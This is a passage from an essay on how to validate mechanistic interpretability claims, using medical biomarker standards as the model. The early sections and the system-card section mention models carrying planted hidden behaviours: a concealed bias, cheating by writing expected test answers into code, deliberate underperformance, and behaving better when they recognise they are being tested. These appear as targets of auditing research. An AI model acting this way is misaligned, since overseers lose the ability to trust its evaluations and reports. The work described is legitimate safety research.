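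SAEs helped in one case. The auditor found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts using chat, eight of 16 using an SAE, and 15 of 16 using automated text tools. The SAE revealed latents for AI governance and criticism of government. In another case, the SAE correctly indicated programming problems, but the auditor never worked out that the model was cheating by writing the expected test answers into its code. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort on them.

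Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the auditor. A biomarker can fail in the same way if doctors do not know how to respond to its results. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same tools. All the behaviours were planted, so problems that arise in ordinary training may be harder or easier to find.

AuditBench also does not penalise false alarms. Every model has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses do not count against a right one. A real auditor also has to recognise when a model has no hidden behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a blinded game where auditors had to tell models that deliberately underperform from normal ones. The auditors got most of the models wrong. Probes gave a useful warning about one of the underperforming models, but they also reacted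 to harmless quirks that the opposing team had added as decoys.

### Circuits as a guide to changing a model

Engineers prune a model by removing the components that seem least important, which makes it smaller. If a circuit correctly identifies the components that do a task, it should help engineers choose which ones to remove. Seth and colleagues removed 30% of the attention heads and other main blocks from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using different methods to rank the components, and measured how much of the model's original 75.5% accuracy on yes-or-no questions remained.

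| How the components were ranked | Type of method | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on the model's error (Taylor) | Conventional | 102.7% |
| IBCircuit | Circuit | 98.6% |
| EAP-GP | Circuit | 92.7% |
| EAP | Circuit | 86.6% |
| EAP-IG | Circuit | 57.1% |
| At random | Control | 51.9% |
| CD-T | Circuit | 50.2% |
| Size of the weights | Conventional | 50.1% |

The best circuit method pruned almost as well as the best conventional one, but the worst did no better than chance. An engineer could not have told them apart by faithfulness, the usual test of a circuit. Across ten ranking methods, those with more faithful circuits tended to prune worse (rank correlation −0.78). That figure comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and the relationship changed direction on other tasks, so the results show only that faithfulness is an unreliable guide to pruning.

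The same group used circuits to choose which weights to update when training a model on a new task. Across 16 comparisons, updating the 30% of weights selected by a ranking method gave almost exactly the same accuracy as updating a random 30%. Updating only some weights preserved the model's general command of language better than updating all of them. The researchers could easily have credited the circuit for this if they had not also tested the random selection, which also had this benefit.

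Circuits may be more useful for quantization, which saves memory by storing weights less precisely. The circuit methods did not do significantly worse than treating all components alike. One type of ablation-based faithfulness score also predicted how much accuracy a model would keep, with a correlation of 0.73 across nine methods. Seth and colleagues suggest that rounding errors resemble mild ablation and advise engineers to measure the effect of each kind of change directly.

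### System cards

Developers also use internal features when they assess a model before release, and describe the results in safety reports called system cards. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. To check for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with that recognition and repeated some behavioural tests. Misbehaviour increased in some of the repeated tests. Anthropic ran a similar check on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

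The decision here is how far to trust the behavioural tests. The natural baseline is the same model without the change, and suppressing random directions equally strongly is a useful further control, because any large edit might make a model behave worse. The method could reveal a problem that the ordinary tests miss, and no prompt is an obvious substitute. But a system card for a single model cannot show that the method improved a release decision, because we would need to know what the company would have decided without it and which decision would have turned out better.

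### Is understanding worth having before it has a use?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to judge interpretability by its present uses. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga, an interpretability researcher, says sparse autoencoders have not helped his own work at all. He still wants the field to improve them because he sees no way to fully understand how language models think without finding the concepts they use.

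Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable where developers cannot collect data that isolates the problem. For example, a model's answers might reflect its estimate of what is true or its estimate of what people believe. If the two estimates match in every case that people can check, no labelled dataset will show which one determines the answers, but examining the model's internals might. Another commenter doubts that this will happen often, since developers could put the same effort into creating better data.

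Medicine supports part of the case for patience with interpretability research. Nobody expects an exploratory study of tumour proteins to reduce deaths, and researchers would discover very little if every study had to. A finding about a network can likewise be correct and interesting without being useful. But the lack of uses matters when a company cites interpretability as a reason to consider a model safe, because that is a claim about utility.

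The answer also matters for how the field spends its effort. Marks expects that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful. The DeepMind team started from much the same assumption, and their disappointment with SAEs followed from it. The assumption may be wrong, since text-based methods could become less effective as models get better at hiding things. One of the DeepMind researchers gives this as a reason to continue with interpretability but insists on strong baselines in the meantime.

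### What a randomised test would look like

A trial modelled on NHS-Galleri would randomly assign auditors to work with or without an interpretability tool, such as an SAE. They would audit a set of models, some with known problems and some without. Both groups would have the same total time, including any time spent learning the tool, and the group without it would have the best text-based methods available. Each auditor would recommend releasing the model, retraining it or investigating further. People who did not know which tools the auditor had used would score the recommendations, with penalties for holding back a sound model as well as for releasing a faulty one.

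Planted behaviours would be the easiest problems to use, but developers could also include old versions of their own models whose faults were discovered only after release. Those faults arose naturally, and the developers now know what they were. The auditors would have to be people or AI systems that didn't already know about the faults.

Such a trial would need far more than four teams. If auditors succeed 35.5% of the time without the tool, as in AuditBench, about 180 independent audits in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 50%. AI auditors make it practical to run that many, but repeated audits of one model are not independent. AuditBench ran its chat-only auditor 896 times, but across only 14 behaviours. A trial whose results are meant to apply to new kinds of problem would need many more behaviours.

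TAILORx suggests a cheaper design for a monitor in daily use. A company could run a probe and a text classifier on the same traffic and, whenever they disagree, randomly choose which one's recommendation to follow. The choice makes no difference when they agree. A human would check any risky answer before it went out. The company would then compare the two monitors on harm prevented, legitimate users blocked and cost of review. It would also need people to examine a random sample of the prompts that neither monitor flagged, because comparing disagreements cannot reveal attacks that both miss.

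## What would a validation standard for interpretability contain?

Randomised trials come at the end of validation, and most interpretability claims are far from ready for one. A standard would mainly have to cover the earlier steps, setting out what researchers should do and record before anyone else relies on a claim. Medical researchers have been writing such rules since 2001, with mixed results.

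### What reporting rules achieved in medicine

Under MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment, 2001), researchers who study gene activity should share their raw data and describe their samples, instruments and processing steps. STARD (2003) lists what researchers should report when they study a diagnostic test, such as how they chose the patients and whether the people reading the test knew the diagnosis. REMARK (2005) is a similar list for studies of tumour markers that predict how a cancer will progress.

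STARD and REMARK apply to the paper, not the study. A researcher can satisfy STARD by reporting truthfully that nobody was blinded.

Reporting improved slowly. Diagnostic studies in leading journals reported an average of 11.9 of STARD's 25 items in 2000, 13.6 in 2004 and 15.3 in 2012. REMARK made even less difference. In a 2017 comparison, tumour marker papers covered about 53% of the checked items before the guideline and 58% after it, and papers that cited REMARK did hardly any better than papers from the same period that didn't.

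MIAME had the more practical aim of sharing data so that other people could repeat an analysis. In 2009 John Ioannidis and colleagues tried to reproduce one result from each of 18 gene-activity papers in *Nature Genetics*, which required authors to make such data public. They reproduced two results, partly reproduced six and could not reproduce ten, mainly because data were unavailable. Public data can still be very valuable. The statisticians who exposed the Duke group's errors relied on data the group had posted.

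There is little evidence that these rules made the studies themselves better. Rules that bind researchers before they see their results may do more. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. They found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other things also changed over that period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

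### A platform for continuous review

Interpretability has no established equivalent. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME as a precedent, along with GRADE, which medical reviewers use to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They don't offer a finished checklist, but want researchers to develop one by continuously reviewing each other's work, including after publication.

Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for replications, negative results and criticisms of specific claims, because much of the useful checking never appears in a paper. For example, one researcher retested a well-known circuit with a stricter method and reported in a forum comment that the circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Points on which experts repeatedly agree on the platform would become guidelines. The platform would also link each claim to the evidence and assumptions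 behind it, and alert people who follow the claim if one of those assumptions turned out to be false.

In an invented example of an audit, a model reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. Researchers claim in a study to have found the components responsible. The auditors reproduce the study's main results on new prompts but notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent".

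Suppose a model gives "urgent" a probability of 30%, "not urgent" 30% and other words 40%, and patching a component changes these to 45%, 45% and 10%. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but the model is still no more likely to choose it than "not urgent". A replication that also measured only the probability of "urgent" would miss this.

The platform would need many active users, and Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited them.

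### Five kinds of validity

The website Mechanistic Validity already offers a more detailed scheme, with about 27 criteria for judging claims about circuits. It groups them under five kinds of validity, four of which come from a framework that social scientists developed for judging experiments.

| Kind of validity | Question | Main source of the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the claimed mechanism a clear, testable idea? | Philosophy of science |
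| Measurement | Are the measurements reliable? | Measurement theory |
| Internal | Does this part of the network really do the computation? | Neuroscience |
| External | How large and selective is the effect, and where else does it hold? | Pharmacology |
| Interpretive | Does the explanation go further than the evidence? | Interpretability |

Each claim then receives one of five grades, described in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*. The idea of grades with named conditions for moving up or down comes partly from GRADE. A claim's weakest kind of evidence limits its grade, so excellent causal evidence cannot make up for an unreliable measurement. The examples below come from Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, which grades 13 published claims.

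| Grade | Main evidence required | Claims with this grade | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A testable claim and at least one measurement | 3 | SAE latents as units of computation |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism harms the behaviour more than removing random parts of the same size | 7 | The "Mary" and "John" circuit |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, and removing it mostly spares other behaviours | 0 | None |
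| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds on new prompts or model sizes | 1 | Induction heads |
| Validated within scope | Researchers can explain every component and have confirmed a new numerical prediction | 2 | A toy network that does modular addition |

The dose-response curve described earlier transfers well from pharmacology because researchers can vary the strength of an edit much as they vary a dose. The selectivity index is a more doubtful fit. It divides an intervention's effect on its target by its effect on everything else, and Mechanistic Validity adopts the convention that a drug scoring below 10 is not selective. In the paper's invented steering example, accuracy on grammar rises by 7.1 percentage points and perplexity by 0.7, which gives an index of about 10. But accuracy and perplexity have different units, and a cutoff makes sense only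 if both effects are on a common scale. If accuracy were written as a fraction, the same result would give an index of 0.1.

The site is best treated as an anonymous draft, because the pages that set out the framework name no author or institution and contradict one another. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* puts "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported", the reverse of the order above, and states that no published paper has reached the top grade. Mechanistic Validity's *Reading This Site* lists four kinds of validity for auditors to check, not five. The grades therefore carry little authority, but the criteria are a useful list of questions, and readers can check the reasoning against the original papers.

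Other researchers have turned some of these questions into formal tests. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, contain all the parts responsible for it and include nothing unnecessary. Circuits built into a network by hand fitted these ideals, while circuits found in trained models met them to varying degrees. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* uses ideas from program analysis, the study of what software will do, to state axioms that a valid explanation should satisfy.

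### Grading the "Mary" and "John" circuit

Mahale and Asiaee both studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues attributed the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which work in three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others keep later heads from attending to "John", and the last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

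A model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The average difference between the logits for the right and wrong names was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Wang's team then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over other prompts. The circuit kept 87% of the original difference, about 3.1, which makes the right name about 22 times as likely. The team also predicted that repeating "Mary" earlier in the passage would cause the model to make more mistakes, and it did.

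This is strong as a discovery because the claim is specific and led to a successful prediction. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* adds that the name movers' weights have the structure needed to copy names, which is a different kind of evidence from ablation.

The claim is weaker on analytical validity. Wang's team gave no confidence interval for the 87%, so nobody knows how precise it is. According to Mechanistic Validity, later researchers found that the figure falls below 50% with other ablation methods, which would reduce the odds to less than 6 to 1. Mahale's thousands of analyses of the same task often gave different locations for the behaviour. Because those analyses used automatic searches, they show that another analyst might not rediscover this circuit, but they don't show that the circuit is wrong.

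Evidence of validity has to come from new cases and interventions, because there is no equivalent of a biopsy to show which heads GPT-2 uses. The original tests varied the names and their order but kept to sentence templates. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which the circuit and the full model differ most. They found large differences even on ordinary sentences from the original task, so a circuit can match the model well on average and still fail on individual inputs.

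The case study lists other models and stages of training as untested, but later work has partly filled this gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 studies which found that circuits' algorithms stay fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even when the heads that carry them out change. These findings support the three-step explanation more than the list of 26 heads.

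The interventions show that the circuit can produce most of the behaviour, but it is harder to show that particular heads are necessary. When Wang's team ablated all the main name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Other sets of heads may also work. Asiaee found that restoring just three heads during a run on an altered prompt recovered about 96% of the behaviour. This test differs from running the circuit alone, but the result makes it harder to argue that the evidence singles out these 26 heads.

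Specificity is the largest gap in the official grading. To establish it, researchers would ablate the IOI circuit and test another task, then ablate that task's circuit and test IOI. Ideally, each ablation would damage only its own task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a related comparison, in which two circuits found by an automatic search of GPT-2 were not interchangeable. The IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.14 on completing sequences, where 1 would match the whole model, and the sequence circuit scored −0.15 on IOI.

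In 2024, however, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium also uses about 78% of its IOI heads for a more closely related task, naming the colour of an object described in the prompt. The "IOI circuit" may therefore be part of a more general mechanism for picking one item out of several.

The last stage is utility, which requires comparing decisions made with and without the circuit. Predicting which sentences will confuse the model is a small practical success, but it does not provide that comparison. In medical terms, the circuit is a promising discovery with good early causal evidence, but it has no standardised assay or demonstrated utility.

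Mechanistic Validity reaches a similar conclusion, grading the claim "causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported". Some of the details are less convincing. The case study uses 87% for both the share that the circuit keeps when it runs alone and the loss when researchers ablate it, although these are separate experiments. It also rates the interpretation as strong overall, despite noting that nobody has ruled out other circuits. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* adds that the circuit's grade changes with the ablation method, so a grade means little unless the method is reported with it.

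To move up one grade, the claim would need the two-way ablation test, a confidence interval, and a recovery score that either holds up under different ablation methods or is reported with the method it depends on. For "triangulated", a method that doesn't depend on activations, such as analysing the weights alone, would have to find largely the same heads, and the claim would have to be tested on new kinds of sentence or on other model sizes. To reach the top grade, researchers would have to explain every component's part in the behaviour, including the layers between the attention heads, which Wang's team left running. They would also have to state where the explanation stops applying and test it on cases just beyond that point.

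### A minimum record

Few researchers could complete all 27 criteria for every claim. A shorter record could include only the information whose absence caused the failures described earlier. The last column shows what the 26-head claim would still need.

| Entry | What to record | Still needed for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | The decision the claim supports, the exact model and the inputs covered | A practical use, if anyone intends one |
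| Locked definition | The components, measurement, formula and passing score, fixed before the final test | A passing score |
| Null model | The result of the same analysis on a system without the claimed effect | A comparison with random heads for every later test |
| Candidates examined | The number of components, settings and hypotheses tried, including those dropped | A count of the settings and hypotheses dropped |
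| Repeat runs | The spread of results across seeds, prompt samples and reasonable settings | A confidence interval and results from other analysts |
| Fresh data | Results on cases that played no part in the search, and where they came from | Ordinary text and sentences with more than two names |
| Intervention result | Effects on the target and on related tasks, at several strengths | Partial ablations and the two-way ablation test |
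| Baseline | The result of the simplest competing method or explanation | A comparison with smaller circuits on the same test |

Researchers should be able to write "not done" in any row. For example, they don't need an intervention result to claim that a probe can flag certain prompts, but they do need one to make a claim about how the model detects those prompts.

The choice of null model needs particular care. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets a standard for one narrow kind of claim, that a model's explanation of its own answer draws on a particular piece of information. If ablating a component changes the explanation, that component may carry the information, or it may just help the model write fluent text. A random component is a poor control because most components matter little for anything. A better control is a component that matters as much for fluency but should not carry the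 information.

The first two entries are useful only if researchers complete them before the final test. Bugaud proposes a similar order in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, where researchers would register a prediction before generating the test data, check it blind on models they had not studied, and only then intervene. A public time stamp on the record would make it easy to see whether they followed this order.

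### Who might require it

MIAME became influential because journals required it. The conferences that publish most interpretability research could likewise ask for the record with each submission. AI developers could also require it from their staff before citing an internal feature as evidence of safety in a system card.

Regulators have a more direct interest. The EU's AI Act, which Mahale quotes as amended in July 2026, requires technical documentation from companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision. According to The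 National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

None of these provisions mentions circuits or probes. Lan and colleagues observe that such laws specify what transparency is required but leave the method open. A company could probably describe its system's general logic without examining any activations. The quoted provisions also don't specify how good the evidence must be if a company does cite a circuit. The European bodies writing technical standards for the Act could fill that gap by requiring the record. Mahale's filing rule would be stricter because it would also reject claims that depend too much on the analyst's settings.

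### Objections

Some researchers think it is too early for standards. Much interpretability work is exploratory, and researchers often present it that way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), for instance, asks readers to treat its results like preliminary experiments a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. The field also has no agreed goal, as *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* points out, so a fixed test might measure the wrong thing. If a standard had required 80% recovery under average ablation, the IOI circuit would have passed without anyone having to try another method.

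This is a good argument against fixed pass marks, but a weaker one against keeping a record. Medicine requires little of a Phase 1 study, and interpretability researchers could likewise require the full record only when someone wants to rely on a claim. Lan and colleagues argue for starting early with drafts, because the literature will be harder to organise later. Hu and colleagues suggest revisiting the same questions instead of using a static checklist, since a failed check may mean that researchers described the mechanism at the wrong level. The unstable SAE latents described earlier are an example, because the regions they covered were much more reproducible than the latents.

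Checklists can also give false assurance, because a researcher could try many settings for each criterion and report whichever passed. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, nobody can game the framework by piling up one type of evidence, because the other types would still be missing, but this doesn't prevent selective reporting within each criterion. Counting the candidates examined would discourage it, although an auditor may not be able to verify the count.

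Running the code is a better check than reading the form. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an evaluator that reruns a study's experiments and checks whether the results are stable. A comparison version that can read the same files but not run them misses some failures. Even a successful rerun would not reveal a badly chosen measure, like the one in the heart attack example, so someone still has to judge whether the experiment tests the claim.

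Speed is a harder problem. Qualifying bone density with the FDA took 12 years, while developers may replace a language model within months. Lan and colleagues consider a related worry, that new interpretability techniques will soon replace the ones a standard covers, and reply that general approaches such as patching and steering are likely to last. If they do, a laboratory could validate a method thoroughly once and run a shorter set of locked tests on each new model. Medical laboratories similarly measure the same samples on both machines when they replace an instrument. The shorter tests would have to be able to show that a method fails on the new model, since the role-play method for detecting lies worked on three models and failed on a fourth. If a developer cannot finish even the short tests before release, it should not cite the old result as evidence about the new model.

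Finally, demanding standards could favour large laboratories. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes testing methods on five dimensions, including stability and how well people understand the results, but warns that the full set may require too many resources for large studies. The minimum record would require fewer, since many of its entries only ask researchers to record accurately what they did, and random baselines often need no retraining. Mahale tested thousands of settings as a sole author, though on a very small model.

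Access to model weights is the larger obstacle. Outsiders can repeat an experiment on GPT-2 because its weights are public, but only the developer can run most of these tests on a closed model. A government institute or an accredited auditor with that access could run the locked tests instead. Otherwise, a standard would let the largest developers certify their own claims, while smaller groups could neither check those claims nor make comparable ones.
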